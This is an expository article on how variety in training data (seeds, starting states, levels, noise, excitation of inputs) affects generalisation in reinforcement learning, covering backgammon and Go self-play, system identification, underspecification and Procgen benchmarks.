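Training on five seeds was nearly as good as training on 100 for the usual starts, and the benefit of extra seeds persisted when the starts moved outside the training range. Even after multiplying by 20, the new starts may still be close to the training range, because that range may be very narrow. Extra seeds helped much less when observations were noisy. An agent trained on 100 seeds scored about as badly with noisy observations as an agent trained on one seed did without them.

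How much variety an agent needs depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues put five boxes in Thrower and told the agent which one counted, agents trained on 100 seeds still did worse on new seeds. On Reacher, where an arm only has to touch a point, agents trained on one seed scored −11.3 in testing, and those trained on 100 seeds scored −11.4.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that training simulated bodies from a broader range of starting states produced a more general policy, but that learning took more data and reached a lower reward.

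### Backgammon and its dice

In a two-player game, an agent can generate its own training data by playing against itself, so the situations it learns from depend on what both copies choose to do. Pollack and Blair warn that the learner may play the same kinds of games over and over and remain weak everywhere else. They thought this problem was worst in deterministic games such as chess. One of the first great successes of self-play came in backgammon, which uses dice. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned from games against itself and became one of the best players in the world. It used temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts the estimated value of each position towards the estimate for the next position.

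Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that Tesauro's success with backgammon owed more to the game than to the algorithm. To test this, they replaced TD learning with a very simple method. They started with a network whose weights were all zero. In each round, they made a slightly altered copy and had the two play a few games. If the copy won nearly all of them, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. To reduce the effect of luck, they played games in pairs with the same dice and the sides swapped. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately strong program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best player won about 45%, which they believed was level with Tesauro's 1992 networks.

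Their explanation was that dice make self-play explore much more of the game than two deterministic players would, and stop either side from steering towards a narrow style. They did not think randomness was enough by itself. Monopoly has dice too, but an early lead there tends to grow, whereas in backgammon a lucky roll can reverse the game. To check this, they took 100 positions at each stage of the game and played each one out with 200 dice sequences. While the two sides' pieces could still hit each other, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%, so almost every position could lead to a win or a loss, which gave the learner something to learn from.

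Tesauro (1998) disputed the comparison in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*. He ran his 1992 networks against Pubeval for 10,000 games each, and the one closest in design to theirs won nearly 56%. He estimated that the difference was worth 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one. He also repeated their experiment, and his network won at most 41%. Its weights had stayed so small that it behaved like a weighted sum of its inputs, so he suspected that the crude method could not find the more complicated patterns that TD learning found.

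Tesauro's figures show that the learning algorithm mattered a great deal. They don't show whether the dice helped, since both methods trained with dice, and his reply doesn't discuss them. A direct test would train the same network on backgammon with a fixed, repeating sequence of rolls, but neither side reported one. It is plausible that the dice helped by widening the range of positions the network learned from, but the exchange didn't establish it.

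### Go, where the noise has to come from the player

Go involves no chance, so programs that learn it by self-play add their own randomness. In the approach that DeepMind's AlphaZero made standard, the program adds noise to the move probabilities that guide its search and plays some training moves at random. Programs trained this way are far stronger than any human, so the training clearly covers enough positions for ordinary play.

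In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for positions outside those that KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, had learned from. KataGo trains in the AlphaZero style. They froze a copy of it and trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against that copy, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions ("visits") per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

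The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture, often one move before. An expert player on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

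Random moves in self-play are unlikely to produce many such positions, since building and surrounding a large ring takes a long run of unusual moves by both players. Neither copy has a reason to attempt it if both misjudge the result. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way, the same remedy as starting a simulated walker on the floor. The original adversary won less often, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. After further training against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

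Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they built a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the cause of the weakness was the way convolutional networks process the board in small patches. Each time, they trained new adversaries against the defended program.

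| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

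The rows don't form a trend, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. More search still helps the defender. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. A program that combines both kinds of network, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable, according to Tseng and colleagues. KataGo now trains transformer models too, according to a September 2026 update on its training site, but the 78% in the last row is a reason not to assume that this removes the weakness.

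Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. Their evidence is indirect. They ruled out the convolutional network as the cause, but did not test their suggested remedy of training a program against a varied population of opponents.

### How near an unseen case has to be

The nine-round experiment also gives the best indication of how far the benefits of added coverage extend. With a modest amount of search, the final defended program won most of its games against every earlier adversary, but it lost to new adversaries whose rings differed in size, location, or the stones inside them. To a human player, these differences are subtle and the new attacks are no harder to defend against than the old ones.

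The walkers and the mustard-bottle robot succeeded for a similar reason to the defended KataGo, because the pushes and drifts they met led to states like those in their data. Coverage helps with unseen cases near those the agent visited in training but gives little protection far from them. Distance here means how far apart the network represents two cases, and the ring attacks show that a person can't judge this by eye.

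## What does the variance of the training data say about cases beyond it?

Training data can vary in two ways. The inputs can vary, as when a robot practises on floors with different amounts of friction. The outcomes can also vary for the same input, as when the robot takes the same step on the same floor and sometimes slides further. The learner can use variation in the inputs to learn how outcomes depend on them, but it has to average away noise in the outcomes, which hides that dependence. Both raise the variance of the data, so a designer can infer little from high variance alone about how the robot will do on a new floor.

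### Fitting a straight line

Statistics has an exact formula for the simplest case, in which the outcome y is a straight-line function of one input x, plus noise with standard deviation σ. The learner fits a line to n independent observations by least squares. The fitted line always passes through the point of averages (x̄, ȳ), so the prediction at a new input x₀ is ȳ plus the estimated slope times (x₀ − x̄).

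This prediction has two sources of error. The average ȳ has variance σ²/n. The slope has variance σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the inputs from their mean, and an error in the slope matters more the further x₀ is from x̄. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The variance of the predicted mean at x₀ is

σ²(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx).

The variance of the prediction increases with outcome noise and decreases with input spread. The table gives the standard error, the square root of this variance, for n = 100, σ = 1 and a prediction one unit from the mean of the inputs.

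| Standard deviation of the inputs | Sxx | Standard error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined |

With the narrow inputs (0.1), the learner would need about 5,000 observations to predict as well as it does from 100 observations with the wide inputs.

In the last row, every input is the same, so any line through that one point fits equally well and the learner can't estimate the slope. Removing the noise doesn't help, because even a million perfect measurements on one floor determine only what happens on that floor. But with two floors and no noise, one measurement on each determines the line exactly, so a deterministic simulator has an advantage as long as the designer varies the inputs.

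Outcome noise has a similar effect in reinforcement learning. *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and Du, 2023) gives a bound on regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with playing the best policy from the start. The bound depends on the variance of the environment, and in a deterministic environment it stays constant however many episodes the agent plays. It applies only to the environment the agent is learning in.

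In a task with many steps, one random event can add to both the outcome noise and the spread of inputs. A slip on the ice is outcome noise for that move, and it also puts the player on a different square for the next one.

### When the line does not continue

The formula assumes that the line continues beyond the data, and no amount of variance inside the training range can show that it does.

Gravity's pull on a pendulum towards its resting position is proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle from hanging straight down. Within 0.1 radians of that position, about 6 degrees, sin θ and θ differ by less than 0.2%. Suppose a learner takes 100 measurements of sin θ spread evenly over this range, with noise of 0.001, and fits a line. For a pendulum balanced upright, at θ = π, the line predicts about 3.1 with a standard error of 0.005, but the true value is 0. More measurements in the same range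 would shrink the standard error without correcting the prediction.

With much better instruments, the learner could detect a slight bend in the data, but many curves fit that bend and then diverge outside the measured range. Only measurements at larger angles or knowledge of the physics would show which curve is right.

### Noise that disturbs the input

The one exception is noise that disturbs the input rather than the output. In the usual model, Y = f(X) + ε, the noise is added after the function, so observations at x contain information only about f(x), as *Progression* (2024) explains. When the noise is in the input, so that Y = f(X + η), observations at x also contain information about f near x. For example, if a robot's controller always requests a speed of 1 metre per second but the wheels deliver anything from 0.8 to 1.2, the results of that one command reflect a range of speeds.

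In theory, if f always rises or always falls, and the noise is unbounded with a known distribution, the full distribution of outcomes at a single x determines f everywhere. In practice, large disturbances are rare. If the noise is Gaussian, about one in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the average, so a limited dataset can determine f only so far beyond the data.

*Engression* (2023) tests a method built on this model and finds about that much benefit. The paper trains the method on the lowest quarter of the input values in an air-quality dataset and tests it on the rest. Within the training range, it did about as well as ordinary regression. Beyond that range, its predictions stayed accurate for some distance and then drifted, while those of ordinary regression scattered, more widely when the neural network had more layers. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating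 Language Models* (2026) applies a related model to language models, with noise both before and after the function.

Slippery ice is noise of this kind because it changes which move the player actually makes, so a player who always chooses "down" on a square also finds out what lies to the left and right of it. A reward that is randomly 1 or 0 at the goal gives no such information.

### Two systems that look the same

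An agent's actions are also inputs, and its policy determines how much they vary. A good policy can leave them with almost no useful variation.

Let x be how far a balanced pole leans and u the push that a motor gives it. In a simplified model, the lean at the next step is

x′ = ax + bu,

where a describes what the lean does if left alone and b is the effect of the push. Suppose the agent collects all its data with the fixed policy u = −kx, which pushes against the lean in proportion to its size. Substituting this gives x′ = (a − bk)x. The data therefore determine only the number a − bk, and many pairs of a and b give the same number.

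| System | a | b | a − bk at k = 0.7 | a − bk at k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

At k = 0.7, the lean halves at every step in both systems, so no amount of data collected with this policy can distinguish them. If the designer reduces k to 0.1 to save power, the lean in the first system grows by 10% per step and is nearly seven times as large after 20 steps. In the second, it shrinks to about 1% of its original size over the same 20 steps.

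Noise in the environment doesn't solve this problem. If gusts of wind hit the pole, x′ = ax + bu + w, where w is the gust's random effect. The pole then leans by many different amounts, which helps the learner measure a − bk accurately. But the push is still exactly −0.7 times the lean, so the learner never sees the same lean with a different push. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, works through this noisy case and finds that a and b have no unique estimates. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, give the version for systems with many state variables, where A and B are matrices and the policy is u = Kx. For any matrix Δ of the right shape, the system (A − ΔK, B + Δ) behaves exactly like (A, B) under that policy, even with fresh random noise at every step.

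The agent needs variation in u that doesn't come from x. One way to get it is to use two values of k. If the agent measures a − bk as 0.5 at k = 0.7 and 1.1 at k = 0.1, then b = (1.1 − 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.1) = 1 and a = 1.2. Another way is to add a random number v to each push, so that u = −kx + v. The standard error of the estimate of b is then roughly σ/(√n × the standard deviation of v), where σ is the size of the gusts. With n = 100 and σ = 1, the standard error is 1.0 if v has standard deviation 0.1, which is too imprecise to tell b = 1 from b = 0.5. If v has standard deviation 1, the standard error is 0.1, which is precise enough. Here the gusts are the outcome noise, and v provides the spread in the inputs.

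So policies that respond to observations are not a problem in themselves. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström showed in *Identification of processes in closed loop* (1977) that standard methods give correct estimates in a number of cases with feedback, and that the best experimental inputs may even require feedback.

Extra variation does make control worse, because the random pushes disturb the pole. Simchowitz and Foster prove that a learner can't avoid this, because it has to learn the system to keep its regret low, and that requires departing from the policy that looks best. The lowest achievable regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, and simply adding random noise to the controls achieves that rate.

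### Persistent excitation

Engineers call the condition that the fixed policy fails to meet persistent excitation. Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues (2025), in *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, give the standard definition. Put the signals the learner uses into a vector, here w = (x, u). The signal is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers α and T such that, for every time t,

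w_t w_tᵀ + w_{t+1} w_{t+1}ᵀ + … + w_{t+T} w_{t+T}ᵀ ≥ αI,

where I is the identity matrix. This means that in every time window of a fixed length, w has at least a minimum amount of energy in every direction. With u = −0.7x, the combination 0.7x + u is always zero, so w has no energy in the direction (0.7, 1). The two systems in the table differ in exactly that direction, by 0.35 in a and 0.5 in b.

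In several learning schemes, parameter estimates converge exponentially fast to the true values if and only if the input is persistently exciting, meaning varied enough to identify the parameters. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Identification, Estimation, and Learning Lecture Notes No. 17* (2006), an input that doesn't depend on the system's output broadly needs power at as many frequencies as the model has unknown parameters. If the input meets this condition and the model set includes the true system, the estimates converge however large the noise is, though noise slows convergence. According to the same notes, a control system tends to hold its plant at a set point, where the data may not be varied enough to identify the plant.

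An agent may not need to identify the whole system to find a policy that works. In the pole example, every system consistent with the data has a − bk = 0.5 at k = 0.7, so the learner can be sure that this policy keeps the pole up even though it doesn't know a or b. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) studies when this is possible in linear systems with noise-free data. One of its examples is an unstable system with two state variables and three recorded states. The data leave two numbers in the system undetermined, yet exactly one linear policy stabilises every system that fits them. Finding the policy with the lowest cost, however, needs essentially the same data as identifying the system. Data from one policy can therefore justify confidence in that policy while leaving the effects of any change to it unknown.

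Sometimes no choice of actions can reveal how a whole system behaves. Suppose a machine has a second part that starts at rest and that neither the controls nor the first part can move. An experiment gives no information about how the second part moves, or how it would affect the first. In *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026) work out exactly what a single experiment can determine about a linear system with perfect measurements. The starting state and the controls limit the system to a set of states called the visible subspace. All systems consistent with a sufficiently varied experiment behave the same way inside this subspace and can differ arbitrarily outside it. If 7 of 10 dimensions are visible, 30 parameters remain free. Experiments from other starting states can reduce that number, which is another reason to vary where episodes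 begin.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that copying an expert needs less than full persistent excitation. They consider robots with continuous movements and deterministic physics. In some unstable systems, any learner that sees only undisturbed demonstrations can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, relative to its error on the demonstrations. Adding random noise to some of the expert's actions prevents this, because the noise pushes the robot in the directions in which its errors would grow. On a simulated humanoid, noise of equal size in all directions was reliable, while DART, which shapes the noise to fit the robot's errors, sometimes did worse, the opposite of what DART's developers found. The size of the noise may explain the difference, since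 Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues saw large gains on another task only when the noise was large enough.

### Learned simulators

The same problem affects world models, which are neural networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond to an action, so that an agent can plan. If the training data come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, a model can predict well by learning what usually happens next and ignoring the action.

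*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether world models can handle new tasks that have the same physics as their training tasks. In one of the four training tasks, Push-T, an agent has to push a T-shaped block into position, so an expert that is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. In the test task Avoid-T, the agent has to avoid the block instead. Each position and each movement is familiar, but many combinations of the two are rare in the training data. Current world models often failed on the paper's eight test tasks of this kind.

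They also kept the state fixed, replaced the action with others, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. The prediction changed less where the expert's behaviour was most predictable, as one would expect if the model partly ignores the action. Nam and colleagues note that a smaller change doesn't necessarily mean the prediction is wrong.

To separate out the failures that came from the models' handling of images, the researchers trained models that received the objects' true positions. When the agent only had to move through free space, planning with these models worked at least as well as on the original task. When it had to touch objects, planning got worse, and prediction errors often rose 10- to 1,000-fold. A likely reason is that a movement in free space has much the same effect everywhere, whereas the effect of a push depends on exactly where the agent touches the object.

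More varied actions in the training data help a world model predict. In *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), researchers trained two world models, each on the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 further episodes from a robot policy. One model's further episodes came from an earlier version of the policy, whose behaviour was more varied, and the other's came from the final version. The first model predicted better at every time horizon on both tasks. The test episodes came from versions of the policy throughout training, so they included kinds of behaviour that the second model had seen less of.

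Even varied data may not be enough if something else influenced both the actions and the outcomes. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) argues that a predictor fitted to observed actions models the effects of chosen actions only if the data contain enough different actions and a valid causal argument supports that interpretation.

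### Features that always vary together

When two features always vary together in training, as the pole's lean and the motor's push do, the learner cannot tell which of them matters.

Suppose a robot trains on many floors, where the slippery ones are all dark and the others are all pale. A policy that slows down on dark floors earns the same reward as one that slows down when its feet slip. Adding more floors of both kinds increases the spread of colour and friction, but the two policies still do equally well. They behave differently only on a dark floor with good grip or a pale slippery one.

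A partial link is less serious, but the learner still needs more data. In a regression with two features whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This factor is about 5 for ρ = 0.9, about 50 for ρ = 0.99, and infinite for ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.99, the learner therefore needs about 50 times as much data for the same precision.

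Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines it as a situation where several features, such as colour and shape, each allow 100% accuracy on the training set. Ordinary test data comes from the same distribution as the training data, so the features remain linked and testing won't reveal the problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) points out that models can score equally well on such data and still behave differently in use. In the platform game CoinRun, a well-known case in reinforcement learning, an agent trained on levels where the coin is always at the far right can succeed by running right.

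Breaking a correlation in the training data changes what a model learns. Tülu 3, an open language model, tends to add "I hope it is correct" when it answers two-part maths questions, because its training examples did so. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) retrained the model with different numbers of these examples, some with the phrase and some with it deleted. When no example contained the phrase, the model never used it. Otherwise, how often it used the phrase depended on the mix.

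This remedy requires someone to notice the link first. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes a way to look for links that nobody has noticed. Its method trains several models on the same data and forces each to rely on different features. If they all predict well, the data don't determine which features to use, and a person who knows the task has to choose. Using a larger dataset or network isn't enough to resolve this, because an image classifier can learn equally well from an object or its usual background as long as the two appear together.

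## Is added noise enough, or must the training cases themselves differ?

Sticky actions prevent an agent from succeeding by replaying a fixed list of moves, and varied starts show an agent more of each level, but neither adds a new level. An agent could learn to handle every repeated action and starting position in its training levels and still fail on a new level.

### Memorising mazes

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with small mazes. A program built each maze, using its level number as the seed. Each maze contained two objects worth 1 point each, two worth −1 point each, and a key that was worth 0.1 points and ended the episode. An agent that hadn't taken the key within 200 steps lost 1 point, and the best possible score was 2.1. The agent saw the whole maze at every step. The researchers trained agents on 10,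 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on new mazes from the same generator.

Another version had nothing general to learn about the objects. In each training maze, the program flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability 1/2. The flips depended on the level number, so they were the same every time that maze came up. A red diamond could add a point in one maze and subtract one in another, and nothing about the diamond showed which. To score well, an agent had to recognise the maze and remember its flips.

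The table gives scores for the simplest kind of maze, an empty nine-by-nine room. The researchers ran 20 training jobs per setting and averaged the results of the three with the best training scores.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training mazes | Normal rewards, new mazes | Flipped rewards, training mazes | Flipped rewards, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
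| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, every agent had a perfect training score, whether it had learned to solve mazes in general or had only memorised ten of them. With flipped rewards, the networks learned the arbitrary rewards of 1,000 mazes almost perfectly, which shows how much they can memorise.

The researchers then added noise during training, using sticky actions with a repeat probability of 25%, random starting squares, or both. In the empty room, scores on new mazes rose a little, but the agents still learned the flipped rewards almost perfectly. In a larger room with eight obstacles, the two kinds of noise together made it harder to memorise large numbers of flipped mazes. In the hardest mazes, which had tunnels, the noise barely changed training scores, and a large gap remained between scores on training mazes and new ones.

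Noise was also a poor test of whether agents would do well on new mazes. The researchers added it when agents that had trained without it replayed their training mazes. In the empty room, agents that did poorly on new mazes kept high scores under sticky actions, random starts and both together, even though sticky actions had sharply lowered the Brute's scores.

Recordings of one agent, trained on ten tunnel mazes, suggest why. When a sticky action pushed it one square off course, it stepped back and carried on. Its actions depended on what it saw, so it was not open-loop, but it had learned something like a lookup table for the ten mazes that also covered the squares near its usual routes. When it started far from its usual square in a familiar maze, it struggled for the whole episode and achieved nothing. In a new maze, it stayed near its starting corner until time ran out. A distant start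 can therefore expose this kind of memorising, but not the kind learned from thousands of flipped mazes, because those agents could find their way around any maze and had memorised only the rewards. The researchers chose the recorded mazes by hand as illustrations, so the averages are better evidence.

### What noise inside a level can teach

Noise within a level takes the agent to more of that level's states, so the agent learns to recover within that level. A slip moves the agent to a neighbouring square, but the walls and the value of each diamond stay the same. The agent can learn what levels have in common only by training on other levels.

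Atari games show the same limit on a larger scale. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball by a fixed rule, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Sticky actions disturb the agent's own paddle but don't change this link. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) edited the games' memory to make one to four simplified variations of each of 17 games. In one Pong variation, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. All the agents had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and every type scored significantly lower on the variations. Scores dropped least, by about 20%, for agents that receive a list of objects instead of a picture. One picture-based agent, IMPALA, still scored above expert human level on average. In a study, 128 people who had 10 to 15 minutes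 to practise the original game adapted far better than the agents.

Noise can help with new levels when it breaks a misleading correlation in the training data. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) gives an example with four training cases. Each has its own background colour and starting position, and the agent must always reach a square in the middle. An agent that always takes the best route sees each colour only along one path, so the colour predicts the right move. If the agent trains on every state it can reach, each colour appears with every position, so colour no longer predicts the right move.

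This may be part of why noise did help in CoinRun, the platform game mentioned above. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 500 levels. In some runs they replaced a fraction of the agent's actions with random ones, and in others they gave the agent a larger bonus for keeping its choices varied. Either change improved scores on new levels more than any of four standard remedies from image recognition, though the agents needed twice as many training steps. Song, Du and Jackson (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization*, also found that random actions helped in CoinRun. The benefit depended heavily on how much data was used for each network update, and a poor choice could make scores on new levels worse.

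The maze result shows that noise can't be relied on to prevent memorising, though it may still help. It also shows that a good score under noise doesn't prove that an agent will cope with new levels.

### How many levels close the gap

An agent's generalisation gap is the difference between its performance on its training cases and on unseen ones. Cobbe and colleagues measured how this gap shrinks in CoinRun as training levels are added. They trained each agent for 256 million steps, on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply, using either a small network from early Atari research or a larger one. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

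| Training levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 99 | 80 | 98 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 85 | 96 | 73 |
| 4,000 | 98 | 96 | 90 | 78 |
| 16,000 | 98 | 98 | 89 | 88 |
| Unlimited | 98 | 98 | 91 | 90 |

The larger network's gap falls from 33 points to 2 points at 4,000 levels, while the small network's gap is still 12 points. In a second game, where the agent sees only the part of a maze around it, the gap is 24 points at 1,000 levels and takes about 128,000 levels to close.

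Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, then repeated the test on the 16 Procgen games, with 100 to 100,000 training levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. According to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), 1,000 levels are enough in MiniGrid, a collection of simpler grid tasks, because its levels vary less.

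Within a Procgen level, the same actions always have the same results, so agents can learn to handle new levels without any randomness in the game's response to their moves, as long as the training levels differ. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Every episode began on the first level and moved to the next whenever the agent succeeded, much as in an Atari game. The agents became competent on the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

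Varying the physics can serve the same purpose as varying the layout. Packer and colleagues call fixed physics "deterministic", the range around the defaults "random" and the range beyond it "extreme". They chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on fixed physics would struggle in the random range and fail in the extreme one.

Packer and colleagues also tested two methods designed for generalisation. EPOpt trains on the worst tenth of episodes. RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts across episodes, so it can work out which physics it is facing. With PPO, EPOpt raised the average success rate inside the training range from 71% to 85% and the extrapolation score from 48% to 59%. With A2C, EPOpt barely learned anything. RL² never exceeded 46% inside the range. Ordinary A2C scored 77% inside the range and 64% on extrapolation. They conclude that ordinary algorithms trained on varied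 physics may generalise better than methods designed for the purpose.

### Four fixed networks against an endless supply

These experiments date from 2018 and 2019, but the same pattern has appeared in later work on very different tasks. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) compared two simulators in which an agent tests the security of a computer network. The first cycled through four fixed networks of five to eight computers during training, while the second generated a new network of that size for every episode. Both were stochastic, since some actions had a 10% chance of failing.

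The researchers ran the same algorithm five times in each simulator, for a million steps per run. Agents trained on the four fixed networks averaged 195 points on those networks and failed on 100 new ones. Agents trained on generated networks averaged 167 points on both training and new networks. According to Simon and colleagues, the first group failed on new networks because it had memorised responses to the training networks. Even with random failures, an agent that trains on only four networks sees the same sequences of observations over and over.

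The 28-point difference in training scores doesn't measure exactly how much variety lowers scores, because the generated networks may be harder on average than the four fixed ones. An agent that has memorized a network can presumably also skip some of the steps that gather information about it.

*RLVE* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models trained on collections of automatically checked reasoning tasks. Expanding the collection improved all four models' results on 50 held-out environments. A single environment can generate unlimited data, so the amount of data alone could not explain the gain.

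### Guessing a label that the agent can see

The earlier clothing example showed that an agent with few training cases may need to hedge. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty is in the agent's knowledge. In the clothing task, the agent guesses until it is right and loses 1 point for each mistake, so the best way to hedge is to make the fewest wrong guesses on average.

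Suppose that, given the training pictures, a new picture has a 90% chance of being a coat and a 10% chance of being a shirt. The label is fixed and the picture determines it, but the agent hasn't seen enough pictures to know which it is. If the agent has no memory of its earlier guesses and gives the true label with probability q each time, it needs 1/q guesses on average, of which 1/q − 1 are wrong. If it says "coat" with probability q₁ and "shirt" with probability q₂, the expected number of wrong guesses is

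0.9/q₁ + 0.1/q₂ − 1.

This is smallest when q₁ and q₂ are proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1. The first square root is three times the second, so the agent should say "coat" 75% of the time and "shirt" 25% of the time.

| Way of guessing | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "coat" | None if it is a coat, endless if it is a shirt |
| "Coat" 50%, "shirt" 50% | 1.0 |
| "Coat" 90%, "shirt" 10% | 1.0 |
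| "Coat" 75%, "shirt" 25% | 0.6 |
| "Coat" first, then "shirt" (needs memory) | 0.1 |

The best policy tries labels one by one, ruling out each wrong one, and the best policy without memory randomizes its guesses. An agent learns neither policy in ordinary training, because once it knows the labels of the training pictures, it gets no extra reward for having a second guess.

Adding a fixed amount of randomness doesn't solve this, because the right amount depends on how sure the agent is. An agent that gives its favourite label 75% of the time on every picture averages one wrong guess for every three pictures, even on pictures it knows perfectly. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose ways of making a policy more random, including the bonus for varied choices used in CoinRun, can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best one. They also identify some goal-reaching tasks where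 using such a bonus is equivalent to solving the right problem.

The same thing happens in mazes. In Ghosh and colleagues' plain-language account, an agent sees the whole maze from above and picks the move it considers most likely to be on the shortest path. If that move runs into a wall, the picture doesn't change, so the agent repeats the move until time runs out.

How an agent picks its actions can greatly change its score on new levels. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games, then tested each agent on new levels, both with actions drawn at random from its policy's probabilities and with the most probable action every time. In Miner, the random draws scored 5.93 and the most probable actions 0.60. An agent pressing buttons at random scored 1.17, and always taking the most probable action did worse than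 that in all six runs. Keshari suggests that the agent repeats a failing sequence, but did not isolate the cause. The agents had trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual number, so they may have been less sure of their actions than fully trained ones. In FruitBot, the most probable actions did better than random draws, scoring 25.79 against 22.89.

Ghosh and colleagues built a method, LEEP, that tries to add chance only where the agent should be unsure. It works as follows:

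1. Draw four overlapping samples of the training levels and train one policy on each.
2. Form a combined policy that gives each action the highest probability any of the four gives it, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. During training, penalise each of the four policies for differing from the combined one.

When the four policies still disagree about what to do in a state, the combined policy may take any of several actions. Trained on 200 levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the Maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of its untrained starting policy, while LEEP's did not. The researchers call LEEP a crude approximation, since four policies are a small sample of the possibilities consistent with the training levels.

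Demonstrations can also teach policies to hedge. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) hid some task information from the people giving demonstrations, such as the shape of the hole in a peg-insertion task or part of the view in a maze game. These experts explored more, and policies that copied them did better on new tasks. Hiding too much would leave the expert wandering almost at random, and the right amount to hide varies by task.

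### What variety costs, and which variety helps

More training cases usually make learning slower. In Simon and colleagues' comparison, training on four networks settled after about 250,000 steps, while training on generated networks needed the full million. In CoinRun, the agent with the small neural network solved 99% of its training levels when it had 100 of them, but only 89% when it had 16,000, after the same number of steps. If an agent will face only a few known cases, varied training uses steps on cases it will never need.

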